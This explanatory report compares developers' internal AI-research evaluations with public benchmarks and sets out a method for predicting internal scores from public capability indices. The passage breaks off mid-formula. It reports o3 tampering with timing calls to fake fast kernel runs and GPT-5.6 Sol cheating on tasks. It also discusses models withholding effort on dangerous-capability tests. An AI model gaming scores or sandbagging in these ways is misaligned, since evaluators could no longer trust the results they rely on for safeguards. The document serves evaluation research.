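# Checking AI developers' internal measures of AI research ability against public benchmarks

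## What developers report, and what outsiders can compare it with

Companies that build large AI models test how well each new model can do AI research, such as writing training code, finding bugs in experiments and reproducing published results. They report the scores in a system card, a document that presents a model's test results and safety findings. Some scores come from public benchmarks, whose tasks or scoring rules are open, so outsiders can run them on any model they can access. Others come from internal suites, which are private sets of tasks that the developer built, often from its own code and past problems. Outsiders can't repeat those tests unless the developer gives them access.

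Internal and public benchmarks can rank the same models differently. The *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) covers two models released together. On an internal suite made from OpenAI's own code changes, o3 solved 44% of the tasks and the smaller o4-mini solved 39%. On PaperBench, a public benchmark in which a model tries to reproduce machine learning papers, o4-mini scored 24% and o3 scored 18%, which was also lower than the older o1's score. Outsiders can check the PaperBench results by running the benchmark again, but they have to rely on OpenAI's figures for the internal suite because its tasks are in private repositories.

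### Why the internal figures matter

Developers use these scores to decide whether a model has reached a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI sets its levels in the Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking abilities that could lead to severe harm. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) equates the "High" level of AI self-improvement with a performant mid-career research engineer. It rules out that level for GPT-5.2 based on four tests, two internal and two public. OpenAI fits safeguards to each model's profile. For example, its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats three new models as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but not in AI self-improvement.

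Anthropic used a similar procedure in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a threshold called AI R&D-4, which Anthropic tied to the work of an entry-level researcher. For one internal suite, Anthropic set a cutoff of 0.6 in advance. It would rule out AI R&D-4 if a model scored lower and examine the model more closely if it scored higher. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.514.

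Both companies therefore rely on low scores for reassurance, so the serious error is a score that understates the model's ability. But OpenAI cautions that its own results are a lower bound, because better prompting, further training or longer runs could bring out more ability. A lower bound can show that a model has reached a threshold, but to show that it has not, a developer also needs some reason to think that the testers came close to the model's best performance.

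Outside evaluators sometimes depend on the developer's figures too. METR, a research nonprofit that tests whether advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it discarded the attempts in which the model had cheated, which left no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR estimated a time horizon of 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, and did not treat this as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

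### OpenAI's internal suites

The 44% and 39% come from a suite called OpenAI PRs, named after pull requests, the proposed code changes that engineers submit for colleagues to review. As OpenAI describes the procedure, each task starts from a copy of a company repository as it stood before a real change. The model gets a written description of what the change should do and edits the files with command-line tools and Python. Hidden tests then run on the edited code, and the model succeeds only if it passes every test for that task. OpenAI wants to learn when models could take over the job of its research engineers, but the tasks leave out part of that job because someone has already worked out what needs changing.

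Starting with o3-mini, OpenAI corrected faulty grading on a minority of the tasks. It estimated that the correction would raise earlier models' scores by one to five percentage points. The scores of o3 and o4-mini differ by five points, so anyone comparing scores from different system cards has to account for the change in grading.

OpenAI also tested its models on 97 multiple-choice questions and 18 coding problems from its research engineer interviews. By April 2025 its models were near perfect on the coding problems. These problems were saturated, meaning that scores were too high to distinguish one model from another. OpenAI warned against reading much into the scores, since an interview question takes about an hour and a real research project takes from a month to more than a year.

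OpenAI-Proof Q&A, or OPQA, was much harder. It consisted of 20 problems that had each held up a major OpenAI project for at least a day and had taken a team more than a day to solve. The model received the code and the records of the failed or misbehaving run, and had to explain the root cause. OpenAI reported that the best score in December 2025 was 8%. Nine months later, in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI said it had dropped OPQA because some of the problems turned out to be unsolvable under test conditions. Some of the failures were therefore due to flaws in the test, which outsiders had no way to detect.

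The replacement suite, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5.6, centres on 41 real bugs from internal experiments that took experienced researchers hours to days to fix. It includes six tasks in which the model has to rediscover misaligned behaviour or a badly built training environment without being told what to look for. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, which OpenAI still placed below its indicative threshold for High. Another task, KernelGen 1P, has the model write and speed up kernels, the low-level programs that do the arithmetic on a chip, for OpenAI's own hardware. In the NanoGPT task, the model gets one GPU and must cut the time it takes to train a small language model to a target quality. Its score is the fraction of the baseline time that it saves, and the best human solution saves 72.38%. PostTrainBench Lite gives the model five hours to improve an existing open-source model on a chosen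 benchmark. It has 12 combinations of model and benchmark, fewer than the full test, and half the time limit.

### Anthropic's internal suites

Anthropic's research suite 1 consists of six engineering problems, most with a reference solution by an expert. Anthropic set the thresholds below for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Task | What the model has to do | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Kernels | Speed up low-level chip code | 4 to 100 times faster than the baseline, depending on the variant |
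| Time series forecasting | Build a model that predicts a data series | Match or beat an expert's version |
| Text-based reinforcement learning | Write software that helps a weaker model do better at a text-based task | Score above 0.9 |
| LLM training | Speed up the training of a small language model on ordinary processors | Average speed-up of 4 times, the level of an expert solution |
| Quadruped reinforcement learning | Train a controller for a four-legged body by trial and reward | Match an expert baseline |
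| Novel compiler | Write a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language from its specification | Pass 90% of the test cases |

The rows differ in what counts as crossing a threshold. Anthropic used the best single run, a speed-up of 108 times, for the hardest variant of the kernels task, but an average over runs for LLM training. The best result tends to rise with the number of runs, so an outsider comparing it with results on a similar public task would need to know how many runs Anthropic made.

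Suite 2 is closer to daily research. Its tasks come from Anthropic's training materials for alignment research and from scaled-down versions of projects its staff had already done. The 0.6 threshold applies to the overall score, which is an average weighted by Anthropic's view of how good each task is and how well it covers the skills its researchers need. Most of the scoring is objective, but Anthropic acknowledges that the line between weak and strong performance is a matter of judgement.

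### Four public benchmarks

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), built by a team at OpenAI, is a set of 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a given dataset. An agent, meaning a model that acts through software tools, gets the problem, the data and 24 hours on a machine with one GPU, and submits a file of predictions. In one contest, it must predict how mRNA vaccine molecules degrade. Grading code then ranks the file against a saved copy of the human leaderboard. The main result is the share of attempts that would have won at least a bronze medal, which in a contest with 1,000 or more teams means finishing in the top 10%. The comparison with people is imperfect because agents have newer techniques than the original entrants had, and because the team had to make new test sets for most contests, as Kaggle never released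 the original ones.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), also from OpenAI, tests whether an agent can reproduce the experiments in 20 papers from a leading machine learning conference of 2024. The agent must write the code from scratch, without seeing the original. For each paper, the team and one of the paper's authors wrote a rubric, a tree of weighted requirements. The rubrics contain 8,316 pass-or-fail items in total. One item, for a paper on predicting which examples a language model will forget, requires recorded results showing that the method gets worse without one of its terms. A language model grades the attempts, and it reached an F1 score of 0.83 when checked against human graders, where 1 is perfect agreement. People who held or were studying for machine learning PhDs also attempted a few of the papers. On three of them, the best of three human attempts scored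 41.4% after 48 hours of work, against 26.6% for o1. The model was ahead in the early hours but then stalled, while the humans kept improving.

METR built RE-Bench, which Wijk and colleagues published in 2024. *Measuring Data Science Automation* (2025), a survey of such tests, reports that it has seven environments, and that in each the agent must reduce either a model's error or a program's running time. Evaluators need a reference solution to interpret the result. Starace and colleagues note that on most tasks the agent can call the scoring function as it works. They also point to the same human comparison as in PaperBench, with agents ahead early and people ahead later. In the task Optimize a Kernel, the agent has to make one GPU operation run faster. OpenAI reports that METR caught o3 tampering with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs of this task, for instance by altering the timing calls so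 that they recorded an implausibly short run.

Miserendino, Wang and colleagues introduced SWE-Lancer for OpenAI in 2025. *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025), which presents a similar benchmark, describes SWE-Lancer as a set of over 1,400 software jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork, worth $1 million in total. In a typical coding task, the model gets a bug report and the unrepaired code, and writes a fix. Professional engineers wrote the tests, which check the fix by operating the software through a browser. In other tasks, the model acts as a manager and chooses the best of several proposed fixes for the same problem. OpenAI reports both the pass rate and the dollars earned. The human point of comparison is the price paid to the freelancer who completed each job. Of the four benchmarks, SWE-Lancer is the furthest from AI research, and a good score is mainly evidence of ability in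 ordinary software engineering.

### What a shared name can hide

A figure labelled MLE-bench or PaperBench in a system card may not come from the same test that an outsider would download. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI ran only 30 of MLE-bench's 75 Kaggle contests and 10 of PaperBench's 20 papers. By GPT-6 Astra, it had switched to MLE-Bench Revised, which has 72 problems, some of them new. The revision lets agents submit up to three times and see their test score each time, whereas the original let them check only whether a submission was valid. OpenAI also now ranks solutions against a set of strong machine-made solutions instead of human leaderboards, so a medal rate from the old version and a percentile from the new one are not on the same scale.

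The compute and money needed for a full run are one reason to run only part of a benchmark. A single pass through MLE-bench takes 1,800 GPU-hours, and Starace and colleagues estimated that running o1 once through PaperBench would cost $8,000 in model fees, excluding grading. They released a cheaper version that grades the code without running it, but o1's scores on the two versions correlated only weakly (r = 0.48), so the cheaper version is a poor substitute for the full one.

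Scores also depend on the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts during a test. Chan and colleagues ran GPT-4o in three scaffolds on MLE-bench, and it won medals in 8.7%, 4.4% and 0.8% of attempts. In PaperBench, Starace's team tried a scaffold that stopped agents from finishing early and prompted them to work piece by piece. The score of o1 rose from 13.2% to 24.4%, while that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 21.0% to 16.1%, which put o1 ahead. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) also reports dramatic differences for the same model under different scaffolds. A reversal like the one between o3 and o4-mini could therefore arise without any difference in research ability, if one scaffold suited one model better.

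Public benchmarks are also more exposed to contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Winning Kaggle solutions are online, and so is the original code for almost all the PaperBench papers. Chan and colleagues measured how familiar GPT-4o's underlying model was with each contest's pages and found no link with its results. They also rewrote all 75 descriptions to make the contests hard to recognise, and the medal rate barely changed, from 8.5% to 8.4%. This is fair evidence that contamination had little effect on one 2024 model's results, but the team did not claim the same for later models. Internal suites have the advantage that their private tasks are not on the open web. But the tasks come from code that the developer owns, and outsiders cannot check whether any of it went into training.

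### Scores, usefulness and the speed of progress

Public discussion often conflates three separate things: how well a model scores on set tasks, how much it helps researchers, and how fast AI advances as a result. Anthropic's results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 show that the first two can differ widely. On the LLM training task, the model achieved an average speed-up of 5.5 times, compared with the expert's 4. Anthropic also had seven of its technical staff try the model on their own research. Six estimated their productivity gain, with answers from 15% to about 100% and a median of 25%. None of the seven thought the model could fully replace a junior researcher, and four credited most of the gain to Claude Code, the coding tool around the model, rather than to the new model's improvement over the previous one. Guesses from seven people are weak evidence, but even the highest amounts to only about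 a doubling of productivity, well below the speed-up on the training task.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Alan Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to expect such a gap. Benchmarks leave out the friction of fitting an AI system into real work. Most of them test software engineering, while research also includes coming up with ideas and deciding which to test. It is just as uncertain whether helpful tools lead to faster progress. Research acceleration means how many times faster AI capabilities advance than they would without AI help. A team that writes code twice as fast may still have to wait for computing power to run its experiments.

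Some figures that developers publish do not fit neatly into any of these categories. In September 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. OpenAI also said that, by its own metrics, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI gives its agents, but not how much of that work was good. Rerunning a public benchmark could neither confirm nor refute the figure.

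## How a public result can predict an internal score, and what a gap can mean

Outsiders who cannot run an internal suite can estimate what a new model should score on it. They need the suite's published scores for a few earlier models, and those models' results on public benchmarks. If the earlier models that did better on the benchmarks also did better on the suite, a curve fitted to their results gives an expected suite score for the new model, based on its own benchmark results. The gap is the reported internal score minus this expected score. A positive gap means the model did better on the suite than expected from its public results.

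### One capability score per model

The method starts by turning a model's many public results into one number. A plain average would not work, because benchmarks differ in difficulty and few models have taken all of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the alternative behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a public score from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. It adapts item response theory, which comes from educational testing and lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. For each model and benchmark, the formula is:

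expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the benchmark's slope. The formula describes a logistic curve, an S-shape that flattens near 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. On WeirdML, where models write code for unusual machine learning problems, the slope is 0.08, so a model needs about 35 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80%. On the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, the slope is 0.21, so it needs about 13.

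A fitting program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the formula's predictions closest to all the known scores. This works only because the benchmarks share some models. Suppose one group of models took an easy test, another group took a hard one, and several models took both. The scores of the models that took both show how much harder the second test is, so the program can compare models that never took the same test. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* likens this to chess, where players and puzzles both have Elo ratings. In that paper, Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings. They left out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

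The scale is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, because only the difference between them matters. Doubling them all and halving the slopes also leaves every prediction the same. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by setting the slope and difficulty of one benchmark, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI now rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. When it launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

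### A worked example

The scores and capabilities in this example are invented. A developer has an internal suite of 100 tasks. It has published scores for two earlier models: 30% for one with a public capability of 140, and 50% for one with a capability of 148. An outsider can now find the suite's two unknown values:

- The model at 148 scored 50%, so the difficulty D is 148.
- The formula turns a score s into ln(s / (1 − s)) = a × (C − D). For the first model, ln(0.3 / 0.7) is −0.847 and C − D is −8, so the slope a is about 0.106.

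The developer then releases a model with a public capability of 154, six points above the suite's difficulty. The formula gives an expected score of about 65%. If the model has a 65% chance of solving each of 100 independent tasks, luck alone will usually move its score by up to 9 percentage points either way (a 95% range). Tasks from the same code repository may not be independent, which would widen the range.

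Now suppose the developer reports 85%. Running the formula backwards gives a capability of about 164, ten points above the public estimate. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best models have gained about 15 points a year since April 2024. At that rate, ten points are about eight months of progress. But the 85% has a sampling error of about 7 percentage points, and a score between 78% and 92% could mean a capability anywhere from 160 to 171. So even if everything else in the calculation is exact, the lead could be anywhere from five to fourteen months.

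The two earlier scores are a further source of error. The table shows what happens if one of them changes by five points.

| Scores of the two earlier models | Slope | Expected score for the new model | Capability implied by 85% | Apparent lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 50% | 0.106 | 65% | 164 | 8 months |
| 25% and 50% | 0.137 | 70% | 161 | 5 months |
| 35% and 50% | 0.077 | 61% | 170 | 13 months |
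| 30% and 45% | 0.081 | 57% | 172 | 14 months |
| 30% and 55% | 0.131 | 73% | 160 | 5 months |

A change of five points is realistic, since it is about one standard error for a suite of 100 tasks and the top of the range OpenAI gave for its grading correction on OpenAI PRs. In every row the reported 85% is well above the expected score, so an outsider could be fairly confident that there is a gap, but not about its size. Errors can also add up, because the public capability is an estimate too. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol 161 points in September 2026, with a 90% interval from 159 to 164. If the second earlier model had scored 55% and the new model's true capability were 157, the expected score would be 80%, and the reported 85% would be unremarkable.

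With only two earlier scores, the outsider also can't tell whether a logistic curve is right for the suite, because a logistic curve with two unknown values will pass exactly through any two points. A score from a third model would provide a check, and more would be better.

Predictions from low scores are especially unreliable. Epoch AI lists GPT-5 nano at 138.8 points with 8% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and GPT-5 mini at 142.0 points with 19%. A curve through those two results would predict about 75% for a model at 150. If GPT-5 nano had scored 10%, the prediction would drop to 61%. This method would therefore have worked poorly on OpenAI-Proof Q&A, where scores are very low. Ho and colleagues also suspect that their fit overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks on which no model has done well yet. The same bias in an internal suite would make the next model's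 expected score too low, so the fit alone would produce a positive gap.

### How well one number predicts other scores

The example assumes that the same capability drives scores on the internal suite and on the public tests. Published data on public benchmarks support this as a first approximation. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* compares how 15 benchmarks rank the models they have in common. A rank correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs of benchmarks, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Squaring 0.73 gives 0.53, so in a typical pair, models' ranks on one benchmark account for about half of the variation in their ranks on the other.

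A combined index predicts other results better than a single benchmark does. ECI's median correlation with the 15 benchmarks is 0.90, with a range of 0.46 to 0.96, but these figures overstate how well it predicts because the same benchmarks are inputs to the index. In a fairer test, Ho and colleagues took models whose time horizons METR had measured, used about 60% of them to fit a line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, and predicted the rest. Capability explained 85% of the variation. The median for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data for the same test was 62%. An outsider who predicts an internal score is doing something similar, usually with far fewer models.

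Both kinds of result probably overstate how well the method would do on a new frontier model. Models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test, and METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Epoch AI warns that such wide spans raise correlations, and that rankings might differ more between benchmarks for models released within a few months of each other. When a developer reports an internal score for its latest model, the comparisons that matter are with models released around the same time.

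There is also evidence of a second, smaller factor. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis, which looks for the few weighted combinations of scores that capture most of the variation. The first combination gave positive weight to every major benchmark listed and captured about half the variance. The second captured barely more variance than random data would produce. The models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, which did well on tasks that involve operating software and worse on vision and very hard mathematics. The *ADELE technical blog* cites two other analyses, both from 2023, one of which found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and the other a single factor.

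Even a small second factor can matter for an internal suite. Epoch AI also calculates separate indices for mathematics and software engineering on the same scale. According to the research summaries on a staff page, Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry*, GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall, 170 for mathematics and 164 for software. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 overall and 167 for software, so it trails GPT-6 Astra on the general index but leads on the software index. The software index is probably the better guide for a suite built from a company's own code changes. In the worked example, using a capability that is three points too low would create a gap of about seven percentage points.

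It is not clear why one number works so well, but Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, models have a single underlying ability, and anything that improves it improves performance on every kind of task. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers fund progress on all of them at once. Public results would reliably predict internal ones in the deep world, but in the contingent world they would do so only while the developer kept putting similar effort into both. Epoch AI treats the Claude pattern as weak evidence for the contingent world.

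### Comparing trends instead of levels

A developer sometimes publishes its own capability index instead of scores on a single suite. Anthropic's index, AECI, adds the company's private benchmarks to the public data. Anthropic changed the index's name the day after releasing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, to distinguish it from Epoch AI's index. The two use the same kind of formula, but an outsider cannot simply subtract one score from the other, because each fit has its own zero and unit. Putting them on a common scale requires models and tests that appear in both. With few of those, 160 points on one index and 175 on the other might represent the same ability.

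An outsider can compare the growth of a private index and a public one more easily by looking at how each growth rate changes. The slope ratio is an index's growth rate after a chosen date divided by its rate before that date. A ratio of 2 means that progress doubled in speed, whatever the index's units. Suppose that the private index equals the public one multiplied by k, plus a constant. The constant does not affect growth, and k multiplies the growth rate in both periods, so it cancels in the ratio. To calculate the ratio, an analyst plots the best model's capability over time and fits two straight line segments that meet at the chosen date.

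The private index might also have a nonlinear relationship to the public one, and then the ratios would differ. This could happen if the developer's hardest tests all measure research engineering while its easier ones are general. The newest models would gain extra points at the top of the private scale for being good at research engineering, and the private trend line would steepen even if models' broader ability had grown at a constant rate.

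Choosing the break date is a bigger problem in practice. Suppose an index stands at 100, 105, 110, 115 and 120 at half-yearly intervals, then reaches 132 with the newest model. The index rose 10 points a year until the last step. If the break is at 120, the later rate is 24 points a year and the slope ratio is 2.4. Moving the break back to 115 and drawing a line from there to 132 gives a ratio of 1.7, and moving it back to 110 gives about 1.5. A late break lets one unusual model determine the whole later slope. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of Anthropic's method, lists slope ratios for Claude Mythos Preview from 1.86 to 4.28, depending on which earlier model marks the break.

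Analysts can use the fitting program to estimate the date when the slope changed, as Ho and colleagues did. Their estimate was April 2024, with a slope ratio of 1.95. They also tested the procedure on simulated data. When simulated progress doubled in speed, the program usually detected the change within two or three months at moderate noise levels. But when there was no change, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, with rates between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the procedure, in combination with other evidence, to prompt further investigation.

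Later estimates for the public index depend on how analysts divide the data. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* kept the April 2024 break and found that progress sped up by 90%. In September 2026, Epoch AI split the models by type instead. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, advanced by 14 points a year, about 2.3 times as fast as the others, which advanced by 6.

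Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines the shape of the trend by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and testing how well each curve predicts the scores of later models. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best on three of the measures, but several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the growth rate remains uncertain. On the fourth, based on WeirdML, a single straight line did best. WeirdML gives models only five attempts at each task and no external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in the trend harder to detect.

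A fair comparison of a private trend with a public one would therefore use the same models, release dates and break date for both. Ideally, the analyst would choose the break date before seeing the newest result, or report the ratio for every plausible date. Any remaining difference could come from the choice of tests.

### What can cause a gap

A gap in either kind of comparison has many possible causes. The table shows which way each one pushes the internal score relative to the expected score, and gives a test that could help identify it.

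| Cause | Effect on the gap | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination or tuning on public tests | Down, because public results overstate the model's capability | Write new tasks like the public ones and see whether the score falls |
| Tuning on the internal suite | Up | Compare the old internal tasks with similar ones written after training ended |
| Different scaffold or compute | Up if the internal runs had more help, down if they had less | Repeat both tests with the same tools, time and number of attempts |
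| Different task mix | Either | Predict again from public tests of the most similar skill |
| Saturation | Up if the public tests are too easy, down if the internal suite is | Leave out tests with scores near the ceiling, or add harder tasks |
| Lenient internal grading | Up | Ask outsiders to regrade a sample of saved answers |
| Unreleased model version | Up if the version tested internally is stronger, down if it is weaker | Run the released version on the internal suite |
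| Selective reporting | Depends on which results the developer leaves out | Obtain every result for a list of tests fixed in advance |
| Weak effort to draw out the model's ability | Down if the internal testers fall short, up if the public testers do | Let another team try better prompts, further training and longer runs |
| A model that withholds effort | Down if it does so only on the internal suite | Present the same tasks as ordinary work and as a test of dangerous ability |

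These directions assume that the cause is new or has become stronger. Anything that affected the earlier models just as much is already part of the curve, so the method is better at detecting changes in how a developer tests than habits it has always had. If a lenient grader had added ten percentage points to every score in the worked example, the earlier models would have had 40% and 60%, and the expected score for the new model would have been 73%. Its actual score would have been about 75%, a gap of only about two percentage points.

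Contamination, or training on public benchmark answers, raises a model's public score and so makes its internal score look low by comparison. In the worked example, a model with a true capability of 150 and four extra points from contamination would score about 55% on the internal suite, ten percentage points below expectation. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, tune more aggressively for benchmarks. New versions of the benchmark tasks are a good test for contamination because the other causes in the table would not make a model fail them after passing the originals. The new tasks must be as hard as the originals, which testers can check by also giving them to models too old to have seen the originals.

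Tuning on the internal suite and lenient grading both raise the internal score. Running other companies' models on the suite would help to distinguish them. A grader that has become too lenient should raise every model's score, while tuning should raise only the scores of the developer's own models, mostly on the tasks or code that it trained on. Tuning can happen without cheating, because engineers who use a suite every week to choose between training methods will tend to keep the methods that score well on it.

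Gaps caused by differences in task mix tend to persist from one model to the next. Epoch AI's summaries report that in most generations, Claude models have done better on software tests than expected from their general index. Ho and colleagues saw the same pattern on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat its prediction and Gemini 2.0 Flash fell short. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. If a developer's last four models all beat the general prediction by a similar amount, the developer's strength in that kind of task is a likely explanation. A gap that appears with only one model needs a different explanation, such as a new scaffold, a larger compute budget or a change in training.

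Saturation mainly makes the estimates less precise. *A benchmark is a sensor* calculates that a score of 50% on the hardest part of FrontierMath would determine a model's ECI to within about 0.75 points, while a score of 95% would determine it only to within 4 points. The calculation assumes that scores are equally noisy at every level, which the paper acknowledges is wrong near 0% and 100%. In Epoch AI's current method, the noise shrinks as scores approach those limits. With that correction, the error at 95% would be a little more than twice the error at 50%, rather than about five times. Saturation can also bias the gap, because a suite with broken tasks has a ceiling below 100% and a strong model will fall short of a prediction that ignores the ceiling.

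Uncertainty about versions can make even public comparisons confusing. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and placed Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. But Microsoft also tested the model on its own benchmark, and *How good is Mythos?* found that result almost exactly on the trend line. Epoch AI points out that there were two versions of Mythos Preview, which helps explain why people disagreed about how good it was. The mix of tasks could also explain the different results. A system card that gave the exact version behind each score would remove one of these explanations.

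Selective reporting can raise or lower the gap because developers have mixed incentives. Companies prefer to publish their best public results for marketing, which raises the expected score and lowers the gap. Epoch AI tries to limit this by running some benchmarks itself and by using independent leaderboards that publish results, flattering or not. When an internal suite is meant to show that a model is not yet dangerous, a developer may be tempted to leave out high scores, which also lowers the gap. A company that wants to advertise its progress in automating research has a motive to leave out low scores instead, which raises the gap.

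Weak testing and a model that withholds effort are hard to tell apart, since both produce internal scores that are too low. Better tools and more time should raise the score of a model that was already trying, but may do little for one that is holding back. Changing only how the test is described to the model is more revealing. If the model does worse when it has reason to think that a high score would lead to restrictions, poor tools cannot be the reason. Further training on correct solutions might also bring out hidden ability quickly, although a large improvement could mean that the model learned something new. Withheld effort would not show up as a gap between public and internal results if the model held back equally on both.

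Developers use low scores for reassurance, so internal scores below the prediction deserve at least as much attention as those above it. Suppose a developer reports 45% where outsiders expected 65%. Contamination of the public tests would be a fairly harmless explanation, because the internal score could still be right. If the cause was weak testing or withheld effort, the score would understate the model's ability and the reassurance would be false.

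Causes of a gap can also cancel each other out. A model tuned to do well on both the public and the internal tests could fall exactly on the curve, with both scores too high. Outsiders can check for some causes alone by writing new public tasks, switching to a software index and repeating public tests with another scaffold. They need the developer's help to check grading, unreleased versions and missing runs. The developer could help by running its suite on a rival's public model and on its own released version, and publishing the scaffold and number of attempts for each.

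## Internal and public scores side by side in system cards

OpenAI publishes internal and public scores in the same system cards, so an outsider can check whether they move together over time. The table covers six cards from April 2025 to September 2026. "Best" means the highest score among the models OpenAI compared in that card. Two of the internal tests are from the later cards. In Monorepo-Bench, models try to reproduce code changes in a large OpenAI repository, and the debugging suite contains the 41 bugs from OpenAI's own experiments.

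| Card | Internal tests | Public benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | OpenAI PRs: o3 44%, o4-mini 39%. Interview coding problems: both near perfect | PaperBench, 20 papers: o4-mini 24%, o1 23%, o3 18% |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | OPQA: GPT-5 best at 2% | MLE-bench, 30 contests: ChatGPT agent best at 9%. PaperBench, 10 papers: GPT-5 best. SWE-Lancer coding tasks: ChatGPT agent best |
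| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | OpenAI PRs: GPT-5.2 best. OPQA: GPT-5.1-Codex-Max best at 8% | MLE-bench, 30 contests: GPT-5.2 about level with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. PaperBench, 10 papers: GPT-5.2 one point behind it |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Monorepo-Bench: GPT-5.5 slightly ahead. Debugging: GPT-5.5 best at 50.5%. OPQA: GPT-5.3-Codex best at 5.8% | MLE-bench, 30 contests: GPT-5.5 ahead of GPT-5.4 |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Debugging and NanoGPT: GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of GPT-5.5 | MLE-Bench Revised, 72 problems, on a new scale |
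| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Debugging: 78.05%. NanoGPT: ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol | MLE-Bench Revised, 72 problems |

### Whether the scores rise together

Over the whole period, OpenAI's models improved on both internal and public tests. In April 2025, o3 passed 44% of the pull-request tasks. By July 2026, OpenAI was retiring Monorepo-Bench, a similar suite, because scores were close to the maximum, and it was also replacing MLE-bench contests that had become too easy. The internal scores rose, as the public results would have suggested, but this is weak evidence that the two track each other, because models improved on almost everything in those months.

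The order of the models within a single card is a harder test, and internal and public scores agree poorly on it. In April 2025, o3 led on the internal pull requests but came behind both o4-mini and the older o1 on PaperBench. Rankings also differed between the public benchmarks. OpenAI found that o4-mini, the top model on PaperBench, earned at most $14,250 on SWE-Lancer's management tasks, where a model chooses between proposed fixes. Every other model earned far more, including o1 at $137,125. OpenAI traced many of o4-mini's failures to a wrong diagnosis of the underlying bug. An outsider who predicted o4-mini's internal score from just one of these benchmarks could have been far off in either direction.

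The December 2025 card compares GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that can keep working on a task that exceeds the amount of text it can handle at once. GPT-5.2 did better on OpenAI PRs, worse on OPQA and about the same on the two public benchmarks. OpenAI judged the two models similar in capability overall, which fits the public results better than either internal result.

In December an internal score had risen ahead of the public ones, but in April a public score rose while most of the internal ones barely moved. GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 on the public MLE-bench, but OpenAI found only a slight gain on Monorepo-Bench and no significant one on the debugging suite. On OPQA, the older GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest of the three models OpenAI compared.

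There are too few cards to show whether internal or public scores tend to move first. The longest period in which OpenAI kept an internal and a public test in the same form was August 2025 to April 2026, for OPQA and the 30-contest version of MLE-bench. That period gives three dates, on which OPQA's best scores were 2%, 8% and 5.8%.

### o3 and o4-mini with sampling error

The reversal between o3 and o4-mini is the clearest disagreement in the series because exact figures are available for both models on both tests. o3 led o4-mini by five percentage points on OpenAI PRs and trailed it by six on PaperBench, though either difference could be due to chance.

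For the internal suite, an outsider can work out how many tasks it would need for a five-point lead to be convincing. If each task is a pass or a fail and the two models' results are independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference is:

1.96 × √((0.44 × 0.56 + 0.39 × 0.61) / n)

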